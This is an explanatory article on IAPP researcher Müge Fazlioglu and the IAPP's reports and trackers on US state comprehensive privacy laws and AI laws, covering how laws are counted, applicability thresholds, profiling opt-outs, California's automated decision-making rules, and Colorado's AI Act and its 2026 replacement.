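# Müge Fazlioglu and IAPP research on US state privacy and AI laws

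## Müge Fazlioglu's career and her work at the IAPP

Müge Fazlioglu is a legal researcher who studies how the law protects personal data in the United States and the European Union. She is principal researcher for privacy law and policy at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership association for people who work in privacy and AI governance (the laws, policies and internal controls that direct how organizations build and use AI). She writes the association's annual report on state privacy laws and its studies of what consumers think about privacy and AI. Much of this work exists because Congress has never passed a general privacy statute. States have instead written their own since 2018, and a growing number have gone on to legislate about AI.

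Fazlioglu earned a law degree at Marmara University in Istanbul and a master's in law at Stockholm University, where she specialized in European law. She then completed a doctorate in law and social science at Indiana University's Maurer School of Law. According to the IAPP's profile, *Müge Fazlioglu*, before joining the association she was a research fellow at two Indiana University centers, one for cybersecurity and one for law and ethics in health information. The European Parliament, the Congressional Research Service and the United Nations have cited her research. The slides for the IAPP's *EU digital law and policy* show that she was still principal researcher in January 2026, when she moderated a web conference on the AI Act, the Data Act and other recent European laws.

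### The IAPP and its neutrality

The IAPP was founded in 2000 and is based in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. It publishes research and news, runs conferences, and sells training and professional certification. The IAPP's *Mission and background* gives its size as more than 100,000 professionals in 155 countries. Three of its four credentials are in privacy and the fourth is in AI governance. AI is a recent addition to its mission. Newman and Swift (2026) reported in *Global data-protection, AI pros set to converge on DC for IAPP summit* that the 2026 summit was the first whose title named a subject besides privacy.

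The IAPP calls itself policy neutral. It does not lobby or take positions on privacy policy, according to Grant Thornton's undated note *IAPP (The International Association of Privacy Professionals): Background*. IAPP staff and members can still publish personal opinions under their own names. *A view from DC*, a December 2026 column by Zweifel-Keegan, the managing director of the Washington office, carries an editor's note that restates the neutrality and adds that opinion pieces let members hear a broad spectrum of views.

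Most of Fazlioglu's output is legal analysis of what a statute covers, what it requires and how it differs from other statutes. In her introduction to the 2025 edition of her annual survey, *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report 2025*, Fazlioglu (2025) goes little further than remarking that a fight in Congress over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is easy to imagine, and she does not say who ought to win it. Her opinions appear mainly in signed articles rather than in the big reports. The articles' subjects include facial recognition and racial justice, the politics of privacy bills during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Snowden disclosures ten years on.

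Even if the IAPP is neutral about policy, it stands to gain when the laws its researchers describe multiply, whatever they require, because it trains and certifies people whose jobs exist largely because of those laws. Some of its research also has commercial partners. OneTrust, which sells privacy compliance software, co-sponsored the IAPP's article series *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, to which Fazlioglu contributed, and the accounting firm KPMG collaborated with the IAPP on a large study of privacy risk. These interests are of little concern in summaries of statutes, which anyone can check against the text, but they deserve more thought in research on what kind of staff and training an organization needs.

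### Risk and sensitive information

Fazlioglu's dissertation examined the risk-based approach to privacy in the EU and the United States, and the role of information sensitivity in managing risk.

A privacy law can impose the same duties on every use of personal data, or it can take a risk-based approach, in which the duties grow with the harm a use could do to people. A bakery that keeps customers' birthdays to send them coupons and an insurer that uses medical records to set premiums both process personal data, but a leak or an error at the insurer could do far more harm. Under a risk-based approach, the insurer would therefore have to do much more than the bakery, including working out beforehand who could be harmed, how likely and serious the harm would be, and which safeguards would reduce it.

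The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *A Risk-based Approach to Privacy* (2014), a white paper from a think tank that works closely with industry, starts from the premise that privacy laws exist to protect people, not data, and then considers which threats and harms people need protection from. Part of the argument for this approach is that new uses of data strain the limited resources of companies and regulators, so both have to set priorities. But the organization that wants to use the data usually estimates the risk itself, and it has a reason to find that the risk is low.

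Lawmakers can list kinds of data they consider sensitive, such as data about health or religion, and attach stricter duties to them, so that they don't have to be assessed anew in each case. But ordinary data can reveal the facts the list is supposed to protect. Location records may show that someone visits a cancer clinic every week. A home address is harmless in most directories but dangerous if it reveals who is staying at a women's shelter.

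Her later academic work also covered this subject. *Beyond the “Nature” of Data* (Fazlioglu, 2019), an article in the *Fordham Urban Law Journal*, examines the obstacles to protecting sensitive information in the EU and the United States. The title refers to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives extra protection to data that are "by their nature" particularly sensitive, a simple example of the list method. An earlier article, in *International Data Privacy Law*, dealt with the conflict between the right to be forgotten and freedom of expression online.

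The state statutes that she now analyzes still use both methods. Fazlioglu found in 2025 that every one of them classifies at least some types of information as sensitive. The laws generally also call for data protection assessments, which are documented reviews of the risks of a particular use of personal data. A company may therefore have to check whether its data is of a type listed as sensitive and also assess the risks of using it.

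### State laws in place of a federal one

Congress has passed privacy laws for particular fields, such as health care and credit reporting, but none for personal data in general. Fazlioglu compared two rival Senate proposals for a general privacy law around the end of 2019, wrote about another bill in 2020, and analyzed the draft of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act when it appeared. None of these became law, and neither did the American Privacy Rights Act, which followed in 2024.

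California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018. Such a law covers personal data generally and isn't limited to one industry, one kind of data or one or two rights. It typically lets people see, correct and delete the data a company holds on them, and opt out of its sale or use for targeted advertising. By Fazlioglu's account, Virginia and Colorado followed in 2021, Utah and Connecticut in 2022, seven more states in 2023 and another seven in 2024, for a total of nineteen. No other state had passed one by July 2025, but eight had amended theirs.

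Francis (2025), in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, also counted 19 states between June 2018 and June 2024. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants Congress to intervene, put the number at 21 in June 2026. Such totals depend on the date and on which laws the person counting considers comprehensive.

People who study these laws disagree about how much trouble the differences between them cause. The foundation's report, ITIF (2026), calls the patchwork unworkable in the long term. TeachPrivacy's *U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), a guide from a training company, acknowledges that the laws can look daunting but finds that they have more similarities than differences. These views can be reconciled, because two statutes can grant nearly the same rights and still apply to different companies.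 Each state sets its own thresholds for revenue and for the amount of data processed, so a business has to check them state by state before it can benefit from the similarities.

AI legislation came next, and faster. According to IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024), states first addressed their own governments' use of AI or set up task forces to study it. The spread of generative AI then turned their attention to private companies. By October 2025, the tracker listed California, Colorado, Texas and Utah as the four states with cross-sectoral AI laws, which apply across industries.

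More state AI laws have followed. Zweifel-Keegan describes New York's and Illinois's laws on the most advanced AI models as copies of a 2025 California law. According to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026), the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027 and generally applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In February 2027, a Washington State law will start requiring the companies it covers to offer a free tool that helps people tell whether the companies' systems generated or altered a piece of content.

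In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws aimed at AI and automated decision-making, but the Senate removed it from the budget bill. Fazlioglu observed that the episode had revealed support and opposition within both parties. JD Supra's *On the Ninth Day of Data… State of the States* notes that an executive order later directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Such an order can lead to lawsuits against state statutes but cannot repeal them.

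### Who wrote what

The IAPP publishes so much on these subjects that readers can easily credit Fazlioglu with her colleagues' work. The most likely source of confusion is the IAPP's legislation trackers, which are regularly updated charts showing how far each bill has progressed and which of a list of provisions it contains. Three are relevant here. *US State Privacy Legislation Tracker*, by David Botero, covers state privacy bills. Botero and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan are both credited with the state AI tracker. The third, which covers federal privacy bills, appears on Fazlioglu's profile.

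Attributing the IAPP's reports also requires care. Katharina Koerner and Jake Frazier wrote its 2023 *Privacy and AI Governance Report*, which covers a subject close to Fazlioglu's. Her profile does not list the AI Governance Profession Reports, the association's studies of people who work in AI governance.

| Work | Credit |
|---|---|
| US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report | Fazlioglu, with colleagues in 2024 and alone in 2025 |
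| Privacy and Consumer Trust Report; Consumer Perspectives of Privacy and Artificial Intelligence | Fazlioglu, on her profile |
| US Federal Privacy Legislation Tracker | Fazlioglu, on her profile |
| US article in the global AI governance series, February 2024 | Fazlioglu |
| The same US article, current version | C. Kibby, Richard Sentinella and Antony Hilton |
| US State Privacy Legislation Tracker | Botero |
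| US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker | Botero and Zweifel-Keegan |
| Privacy and AI Governance Report, 2023 | Koerner and Frazier |

Fazlioglu was the sole author of the February 2024 version of the US article in the global series. The current version, in *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, is by Kibby, Sentinella and Hilton, although its first sentence is nearly the same as hers and it quotes the same passage about the beginnings of AI research at Dartmouth College. Anyone who quotes the article as Fazlioglu's should therefore use the 2024 version.

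### Her 2023 article on federal AI governance

Fazlioglu's profile also lists *US federal AI governance: Laws, policies and strategies*, which the IAPP (2023) published without a byline. Most of it dates from mid-2023, when ChatGPT was drawing about 1.8 billion visits a month and the EU had not yet finished its AI Act. According to the article, US regulators would, in the short term, mostly work out how existing laws apply to AI, and new laws written for AI would matter less.

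Fazlioglu writes that until 2019, Congress's interest in AI was mostly in self-driving vehicles and national security. The laws it passed tended to organize the government's own efforts. A defense act for 2019 wrote a definition of AI into law and required the Pentagon to appoint a coordinator. The National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, expanded research and set up a White House office to oversee national strategy. Neither law set rules for how private companies could treat their customers.

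The agencies were more active. In April 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division jointly declared that their existing powers cover automated systems. The FTC could already enforce a broad ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It pointed out that lenders had been applying credit laws from the 1970s to machine-based underwriting for decades.

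The article's clearest example of an old law binding a new technology is credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which never mentions AI, requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for turning them down. Some machine-learning models are so complex that even the lender cannot tell why they scored an applicant badly. The consumer bureau's position was that lenders still have to give accurate and specific reasons, and may not use a model for credit decisions if it prevents them from doing so. A lender that gives an approximate explanation must be able to validate its accuracy.

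This works because the 1974 act already contained a duty to explain. Where no such duty exists, agencies have less existing law to rely on, and Fazlioglu acknowledges that applying old law to AI will involve significant legal and technical difficulties. She ends the article by arguing that AI is neither responsible nor irresponsible in itself. People and organizations use it responsibly or irresponsibly, and lawmakers have to decide which uses are responsible.

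Her forecast was accurate for Congress, since Kibby and colleagues still begin from the absence of a general federal AI law, but it was less accurate for the country as a whole. Her article mentions state and city AI laws only in passing and treats federal policy as the more important guide to national strategy. Yet Utah had an AI law in force by May 2024, and Colorado became the first state to enact a comprehensive one, aimed at discrimination by algorithms.

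Fazlioglu's 2024 article for the IAPP series covers the states slightly more but still focuses on federal policy. She describes an American approach that relies mainly on agency guidelines and industry self-regulation. Her best example of self-regulation is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. She also emphasizes President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required federal agencies to take more than 150 actions. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The state laws were harder to remove, and the moratorium on them failed a few months later.

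## How the IAPP decides which state laws to count

Fazlioglu's annual report and the IAPP's privacy tracker use the same definition of a comprehensive law. That definition determines which statutes they analyze and how many states the IAPP counts as having such a law. The IAPP explains it most fully in *Defining comprehensive: Florida, Washington and the scope of state tracking*, an undated article that appears to be from early 2024.

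The IAPP leaves a law off its list if the law is narrow in scope, coverage or rights. A law is narrow in scope if it applies only to particular types of data, such as financial or health data, or to particular people, such as children. It is narrow in coverage if it applies to a single industry, or if its thresholds exclude all but a handful of companies. It is narrow in rights if it grants only one or two rights, such as deletion or correction. The tracker's 2024 chart adds "purpose" as a fourth ground, but the IAPP's explanation defines only the other three.

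Even the state laws the IAPP counts as comprehensive are not very comprehensive by international standards. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has no revenue threshold and does not exempt large sectors of the economy. State laws commonly have revenue thresholds and exempt large sectors, partly because lawmakers want to spare smaller firms and partly because federal statutes already cover some fields. According to the IAPP, Americans use "comprehensive" for laws that apply to all consumers in their dealings with larger online companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Anatomy of State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2024) similarly defines them as broadly applicable consumer laws that set baseline rights and duties throughout the economy but typically leave out data about employees.

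### Florida and Washington

The IAPP does not count Florida's Digital Bill of Rights, passed in 2023, because it covers too few companies. Most of its requirements apply only to companies that have more than $1 billion in global annual revenue and either get at least half their revenue from selling online advertising, run a smart-speaker service with a voice assistant, or operate an app store with at least 250,000 apps. California and Utah set their revenue thresholds at $25 million.

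Florida could reasonably be counted anyway. Its law has many features of the laws on the IAPP's list, and some of its duties apply more widely, including a requirement to get consent before selling sensitive data. A few very large companies can also hold data on nearly everyone in a state. If "comprehensive" means that a law protects all consumers in their dealings with larger online companies, Florida's comes fairly close. The IAPP chose to judge coverage by how many companies a law binds, regardless of how many people those companies deal with. That choice makes sense for an association whose members need to know which laws their employers must follow.

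The IAPP leaves out Washington's My Health My Data Act because its scope is limited to consumer health data. But the act defines such data very broadly, as any information that could reasonably be linked to a consumer and that identifies the person's past, present or future health. The IAPP accepts that this could arguably include search histories, shopping records and online research into nutrition or fitness. On that reading, the act would reach much of the economy, and a supermarket might have to comply because of what its customers buy.

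The IAPP nevertheless excluded the act because of its text and its intent. Legislators passed it as part of their response to the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision, which ended the constitutional right to abortion. The IAPP added that it might have to reconsider if the act proved as broad as many people expected. The slides for the IAPP's *Synthesizing US state privacy law* (2025), a web conference that Fazlioglu moderated, note that some people describe the act as "a de facto comprehensive law."

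The IAPP compared its decisions with those of seven other trackers. None of them counted Washington, but Bloomberg, OneTrust and Termly counted Florida, while Husch Blackwell, the Future of Privacy Forum, Sourcepoint and Transcend did not. So if two published totals differ by one, Florida is the more likely reason. The IAPP says it will reassess its definition every year, and it warns businesses in both states not to ignore these laws just because its tracker leaves them out.

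### How a privacy bill becomes a row

A bill that passes the test gets a row in the privacy tracker. The first part of the row shows how far the bill has progressed. Because state legislatures have different procedures, the IAPP reduces them to six stages: introduced, in committee, in the other chamber, in committee there, passed by both chambers, and signed by the governor.

The rest of the row has fourteen columns, one for each provision the IAPP looks for. Nine are consumer rights, such as access, correction, deletion and the right to sue, and five are business obligations, such as giving notice and assessing risks. Botero explains on the tracker's page that an X means the bill includes the provision. In the IAPP's May 2024 chart, *US State Privacy Legislation Tracker 2024*, a P means people can opt out of profiling or targeted advertising, and an L means they can sue only over certain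 violations.

Colorado's row has marks in thirteen of the fourteen columns, all except the right to sue. Iowa's and Utah's have only eight each. The symbols are easy to misread. The column on automated decision-making, for example, stands for a ban on decisions that a business makes about a consumer without any human input. But twelve of the sixteen laws then on the chart have a tilde beside the X, which means that they only let people opt out of certain automated decisions.

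The chart's rows can also go out of date quickly. In May 2024 the chart showed no right to sue in Vermont's H 121. The version that reached the governor contained a limited one, and he cited that right when he vetoed the bill.

The Wyoming legislature posted this chart among an interim committee's papers in 2024, along with the 2023 edition of the IAPP's *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report*. The posting alone doesn't show that lawmakers relied on the IAPP's work. Wyoming has not since passed a comprehensive privacy law.

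### How the AI tracker differs

The AI tracker lists bills that apply to private organizations across industries. It leaves out bills that govern only the state's own use of AI, bills that would set up a task force, and sectoral laws. For example, it omits New York City's Local Law 144 and an Illinois statute because both apply only to employment.

The AI tracker's test is easier to pass than the privacy tracker's, which excludes laws that cover only one type of data. An AI law can appear in the AI tracker even if it covers only one type of system. California's AB 2013, which applies only to generative AI, has its own row. The number of states with "comprehensive" privacy laws is therefore not comparable with the number that have cross-sectoral AI laws.

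In the IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), a letter indicates which systems a bill covers:

- A: all the AI systems that the bill covers, whatever their type
- F: foundation, frontier or general-purpose models
- D: systems that make automated or consequential decisions
- G: generative AI or synthetic content

Twelve columns then cover types of provision, from staff training to outside audits. In each column, a number marks who has the duty: 1 for deployers (organizations that use a system on or for people), 2 for developers (those that build it), and 3 for distributors.

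The March 2026 chart lists Colorado's SB 205 as an enacted law that applies only to systems that make automated or consequential decisions. The law contains eight of the twelve types of provision, of which five apply to both deployers and developers, two to deployers alone and one to developers alone. Texas's HB 149 is marked "A" because it covers all AI systems, but it contains only two of the twelve types. Colorado has since amended its law, so the March row describes the old version. Venable gives January 2027 as the new version's effective date.

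The IAPP warns that a check mark "does not imply identical obligations across proposals." For example, one column of the chart covers both explanations of AI-assisted decisions and reports of AI incidents, on the grounds that both give someone information about a system's behavior after the fact. A law requiring lenders to explain rejections to applicants would get the same mark in that column as a law requiring developers to tell the government about dangerous failures. The chart is useful for finding laws to compare, but readers have to consult the laws themselves to see how their obligations differ.

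The tracker's exclusions are becoming more important. According to the IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, lawmakers in 2026 turned from omnibus bills to narrower ones, most visibly on chatbots, health-related systems and algorithmic pricing. A bill that applies only to health care would not appear in the chart, even if it affected many hospitals.

The IAPP's March 2026 chart has 65 rows, eight of them for enacted laws. For 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum counted 210 AI bills and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 1,033. The comparison is rough because the years differ and many legislatures were still in session in March. But anyone who used the chart to judge how much state lawmakers are doing about AI would greatly underestimate their activity. The chart is more useful to a company that wants to know which bills could affect it regardless of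 its industry.

### Bills considered and enacted

The IAPP's annual *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report* (2024) adds a history of the privacy bills that meet the definition. Its figures for the final year covered run only to July.

| Year | Bills considered | Bills enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | 1 |
| 2019 | 16 | 0 |
| 2020 | 24 | 1 |
| 2021 | 29 | 2 |
| 2022 | 59 | 2 |
| 2023 | 59 | 7 |
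| 2024 | 41 | 7 |

Altogether, states considered 230 bills and enacted 20, or about 9%. The success rate rose from 2 of 59 bills in 2022 to 7 of 59 in 2023 and 7 of 41 in 2024. One possible reason is that later legislatures had a model to work from. Every state but California initially based its law on a version of the Washington Privacy Act, a 2019 bill that Washington never passed.

The 20 enactments come from 19 states because California appears twice. Its legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act in 2018, and its voters approved the California Privacy Rights Act, a ballot measure that amended the first law, in 2020. Counting that amendment is slightly inconsistent, since Colorado and Virginia amended their laws in 2024 and neither amendment appears among that year's seven enactments. Francis and Stauss (2025), in *Retrospective*, an article for the IAPP, wrote that 2025 might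 be the first year since 2020 without a new comprehensive state law, so they evidently did not count California's 2020 measure as a new law. The number of states is safer to quote because it doesn't depend on how one classifies amendments.

No state joined the list in 2025, although Francis and Stauss note that legislators introduced hundreds of consumer privacy bills that year, a much larger category than the one the IAPP tracks. Colorado, Connecticut, Kentucky, Montana, Oregon, Texas, Utah and Virginia had amended their laws by the middle of the year. Fazlioglu describes these eight as half of the states that have enacted laws, although eight of nineteen is closer to two-fifths.

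### Who has to comply

The privacy tracker has no column showing which companies a law covers. In the May 2024 chart, Nebraska's and Tennessee's rows contain the same marks. But according to the IAPP report, Nebraska's law had no minimum number of consumers, while Tennessee's exempted any company with $25 million or less in annual revenue. Tennessee's law covered larger companies only if they processed data on at least 175,000 Tennesseans, or on at least 25,000 if they made more than half their revenue from selling personal data.

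Most of the other laws similarly apply to companies that do business in the state and meet one of two thresholds. One is the number of residents whose data the company processes. The other usually combines a lower number of residents with a minimum share of revenue from selling data. Total revenue matters in only a few states. Tennessee and Utah require $25 million in addition to meeting one of the other thresholds. In California, revenue is an alternative to those thresholds, so a company with that much must comply even if it has data on very few Californians.

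The report also expresses the thresholds as a share of each state's population. In 2024, Maryland and Delaware both had a threshold of 35,000 consumers, which was about 0.6% of Maryland's roughly six million residents and 3.4% of Delaware's roughly one million. Tennessee had the highest threshold in number, but it was only 2.5% of the state's population. Montana's threshold of 50,000 was less than a third of Tennessee's but was the highest share of population, at 4.4%.

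| State | Consumers | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska and Texas, 2024 | No minimum | 0% |
| California, 2024 | 100,000 | 0.3% |
| Maryland, 2024 | 35,000 | 0.6% |
| Tennessee, 2024 | 175,000 | 2.5% |
| Delaware, 2024 | 35,000 | 3.4% |
| Delaware, from January 2027 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| Montana, 2024 | 50,000 | 4.4% |
| Vermont, from January 2028 | 35,000 | 5.4% |

Suppose a national retailer had data on slightly more than 1% of each state's residents in 2024. It would have met this threshold in California and Maryland but not in Delaware, Tennessee or Montana.

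In 2027 the same retailer would also have to comply in Delaware. The law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026) reports that Delaware's threshold will fall to 10,000 consumers on January 1, 2027. For companies that get more than 20% of their revenue from selling personal data, it will fall from 10,000 to 5,000. Some third parties that receive data from a covered company will have to comply even if they meet neither threshold.

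Other states have made exceptions to their thresholds. TeachPrivacy notes that Montana's threshold no longer applies when a company handles data about minors, and that Utah now covers carmakers of any size that collect personal data. According to Venable, a New Jersey ban on selling sensitive data has applied to any person or organization since June 2026. A company below every threshold in the 2024 report can therefore still have duties under these laws.

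The main threshold in Vermont's new law also looks low or high depending on the measure. Mayer Brown's *Vermont Enacts Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law* (2026) describes the law's thresholds as relatively low, and 35,000 consumers is a low number. But LaCasse, in *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law*, reports that this is 5.4% of the state's population, a higher share than any in the 2024 report. The law is broader than that figure suggests, because it also covers companies that process sensitive data on at least 3,000 residents, less than half a percent of the population, or sell the data of that many.

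### The count in 2026

Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont passed comprehensive privacy laws in 2026, which brought the IAPP's total from 19 states to 23. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* gives the same number, as does *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026), a November press release from a technology trade association that wants a single national standard.

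Including Florida makes the total 24. TeachPrivacy's July 2026 guide includes it, and Mayer Brown likewise calls Vermont the 24th state. LexisNexis' *Consumer privacy remains focus for state legislators* gives the IAPP's 23 and explains that the count excludes Florida, which is the clearest way to report the number. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's figure of 21, also from June, may predate the latest laws.

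Of these 23 laws, 19 are already in force, according to DRM's *The Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act* (2026). Louisiana's and Oklahoma's take effect on January 1, 2027, Alabama's in May 2027 and Vermont's at the start of 2028. A company checking its current duties should therefore start with the 19, while one planning for the next two years needs all 23 and probably Florida's as well.

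The total may soon rise again. At the end of June 2026, LexisNexis reported that comprehensive bills in Massachusetts and Pennsylvania had passed one chamber and moved to the other, and that bills in Michigan and North Carolina were in committee. Massachusetts seemed especially close. WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026) reported a vote of 146 to 0 in early June. But the state still had no such law in mid-October, when *To maximize consumer protection, new data privacy law must include a ‘private right of action’* (Suresh, 2026) urged legislators to let people sue companies that violate the proposed law.

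## Profiling and automated decisions in state privacy and AI laws

A privacy law can govern AI without naming it, because many AI systems use personal data to make predictions about people. Privacy statutes call this profiling, which they define as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as health, finances or behavior. The definition doesn't depend on the technology, so it covers a simple points system as well as a machine-learning model that predicts who will repay a loan.

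### The right to opt out of profiling

In the IAPP's 2024 report, Fazlioglu and her colleagues found that 17 of the 19 states with comprehensive privacy laws, all except Iowa and Utah, let people opt out of profiling. Under these opt-out laws, companies can profile anyone who hasn't objected.

The right usually covers only profiling that contributes to important decisions. Virginia's law, for example, limits it to profiling for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as granting or denying someone a loan, housing, insurance, a job or health care. It does not cover a streaming service's predictions about which films a customer will enjoy.

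Some states narrow the right further by limiting it to "solely automated" decisions, as Connecticut did in its original 2022 law. Suppose software recommends rejecting an applicant, and an employee glances at the recommendation and approves it. In Virginia the right still applies because profiling contributed to the decision, but under a "solely automated" rule the company can argue that a human decided. Unless the law specifies what the human has to do, a company could avoid the right by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

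Exemptions also make the right weaker than the list of important decisions suggests. According to the 2024 report, every state except California exempts data about employees, and Colorado's privacy law also excludes job applicants. All 19 laws exempt data covered by the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, and all exempt at least some financial and health data or organizations covered by federal privacy rules. Much of the profiling in hiring, lending and medicine is therefore outside these laws.

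Most of the states also require a data protection assessment for uses of data that pose a heightened risk of harm. Iowa and Utah are again the exceptions. Delaware, Indiana and Virginia specifically require companies to assess profiling. Unlike an opt-out, an assessment can protect people who have never heard of the software, because the company has to consider the risks even if nobody objects. But the people being profiled normally don't get to see the assessment.

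### A refused rental application

Suppose that Dana applies for an apartment owned by a large property company. The company's software predicts whether applicants will pay their rent on time, using their application forms and the company's own records of past tenants. One record wrongly shows that Dana paid late three times at another of its buildings. The software gives her a low score, and the company turns her down. (If the score had come from a credit report, the federal exemption might apply. If the landlord were a small business, Minnesota's privacy law would exempt it.)

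Utah's privacy law lets Dana ask for a copy of her data but gives her no right to object to the profiling. Other laws, such as those against housing discrimination, might still help her, but only if she has some reason to think the company discriminated.

In Virginia, Dana could have told the company not to profile her for this decision, but only if she had known about the software before she applied. Opting out after the refusal would affect future profiling but would not reopen the decision, and the right to opt out doesn't entitle her to an explanation. She could correct the record of late payments if she found it, but the company would not have to reconsider her application.

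The 2024 report singles out Minnesota's privacy law for adding a right to contest the result of profiling, such as a refusal. This right includes learning what the consumer could have done to get a different decision. The statute also lets consumers review the data the company used. If the decision relied on inaccurate data, they can have it corrected and the decision reevaluated.

The company could work out what would have changed Dana's result by running the software again with different inputs. It might find that she would have passed if her record had shown no late payments, which would lead her to the error. This is harder with a complex model, because many different changes could raise a score and some, such as being older, are changes she can't act on. Minnesota requires this part of the explanation only where feasible. Even a successful challenge may come too late if the company has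 already rented the apartment to someone else.

### California's automated decision-making rules

California's privacy law originally left the details of automated decision-making to regulations. Those regulations are now final, and businesses must comply from January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan says in a November 2026 column that they give substance to what was essentially a placeholder.

California's rules apply when software processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision. This resembles a "solely automated" test, but California also defines what counts as human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee who approves every recommendation would not pass this test. A company can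 use the same software without being subject to the rules if it trains its reviewers and gives them real authority.

Before using the software, a covered business must explain how it works and what will happen if a person opts out. It must then offer either an opt-out, with the decision made another way, or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Exceptions include some hiring and admissions software that works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. If Dana applied in California and the software decided alone, she could also ask how it processed her information and what output it produced.

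### The Colorado AI Act

Colorado already had a privacy law with a profiling opt-out when it passed a separate AI law, the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205), in 2024. The act regulated "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made consequential decisions about people or were a substantial factor in them. It mainly targeted algorithmic discrimination, the use of AI in ways that unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability.

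Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. Developers had to give deployers information about a system's data, limitations and risks. Deployers had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact every year, and tell people when a system would help make a decision about them. If the decision was unfavorable, deployers had to explain why and let the person correct their data and appeal.

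This approach could detect harms that individual privacy rights are likely to miss. Dana can't tell from her own rejection whether the software rejects disabled applicants more often than others. The property company has every applicant's results and could find out, and the Colorado AI Act would have required it to check. But every deployer would have had to pay for this work, including those whose systems were harmless.

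The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations. Richard Sentinella and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan write in the IAPP's review of the 2025 legislative session that a panel of experts made recommendations and senators proposed softer requirements, but the regular session ended before a vote. According to GovTech, a special session later that year changed only the deadline, moving it from February to June 30, 2026.

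Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the act in federal court. LawFuel reports that the Justice Department joined xAI's side on April 24, 2026, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. The department argued that the act's provisions on diversity violated equal protection because they classified people by their characteristics. Three days later a judge stayed enforcement.

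Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, 2026, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law replaces the 2024 act's provisions with a narrower set. It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it.

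### What replaced it

Colorado's new law has no duty of care against algorithmic discrimination. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that it also drops the annual impact assessments. Companies therefore no longer have a specific duty to look for discrimination beforehand, but they can still be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, and courts will divide the fault between developer and deployer.

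Colorado's AI law is now closer to a privacy law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision. A score or ranking meets that test if it is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. The law doesn't cover spell-checkers, advertising or routine scheduling. It also excludes a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use prohibit that use.

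Zweifel-Keegan's column compares the law with California's rules. He and other colleagues of Fazlioglu's wrote the IAPP analyses of Colorado's AI law cited here.

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses with about $28 million in revenue, data on 100,000 people or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data | Organizations of any size, including nonprofits |
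| Role of the software | Decides without meaningful human involvement | Materially influences the decision |
| Fields | Finance, housing, education, employment, health care | The same, plus insurance and essential government services |
| Before a decision | Detailed notice | Short notice, which can be a public posting |
| After a decision | Information on request | Explanation within 30 days if the outcome is adverse |
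| Human review | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions | On request after an adverse outcome, if commercially reasonable |

Because the law expressly covers residential leases, the property company would have to tell Dana within 30 days what role the software played in the decision to refuse her. She could then correct the payment record and ask for a human review. The reviewer would have to consider the underlying evidence and could not simply defer to the software. Dana could not demand that the company correct the score itself, since the law excludes opinions, predictions and scores.

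The new law covers less of insurance and medicine than its list of fields suggests. Insurers subject to an existing Colorado statute on algorithms count as compliant with the new law in their insurance business. Most of the new law doesn't apply to Colorado health care providers covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers. The new law does protect job applicants and employees, whom Colorado's privacy law leaves out.

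Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation first, if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time employee's time.

The attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by January 1, 2027, and these were still in draft in October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that companies should get at least twelve months after publication to comply. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations," which Crenshaw said gave businesses nothing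 concrete to plan around.

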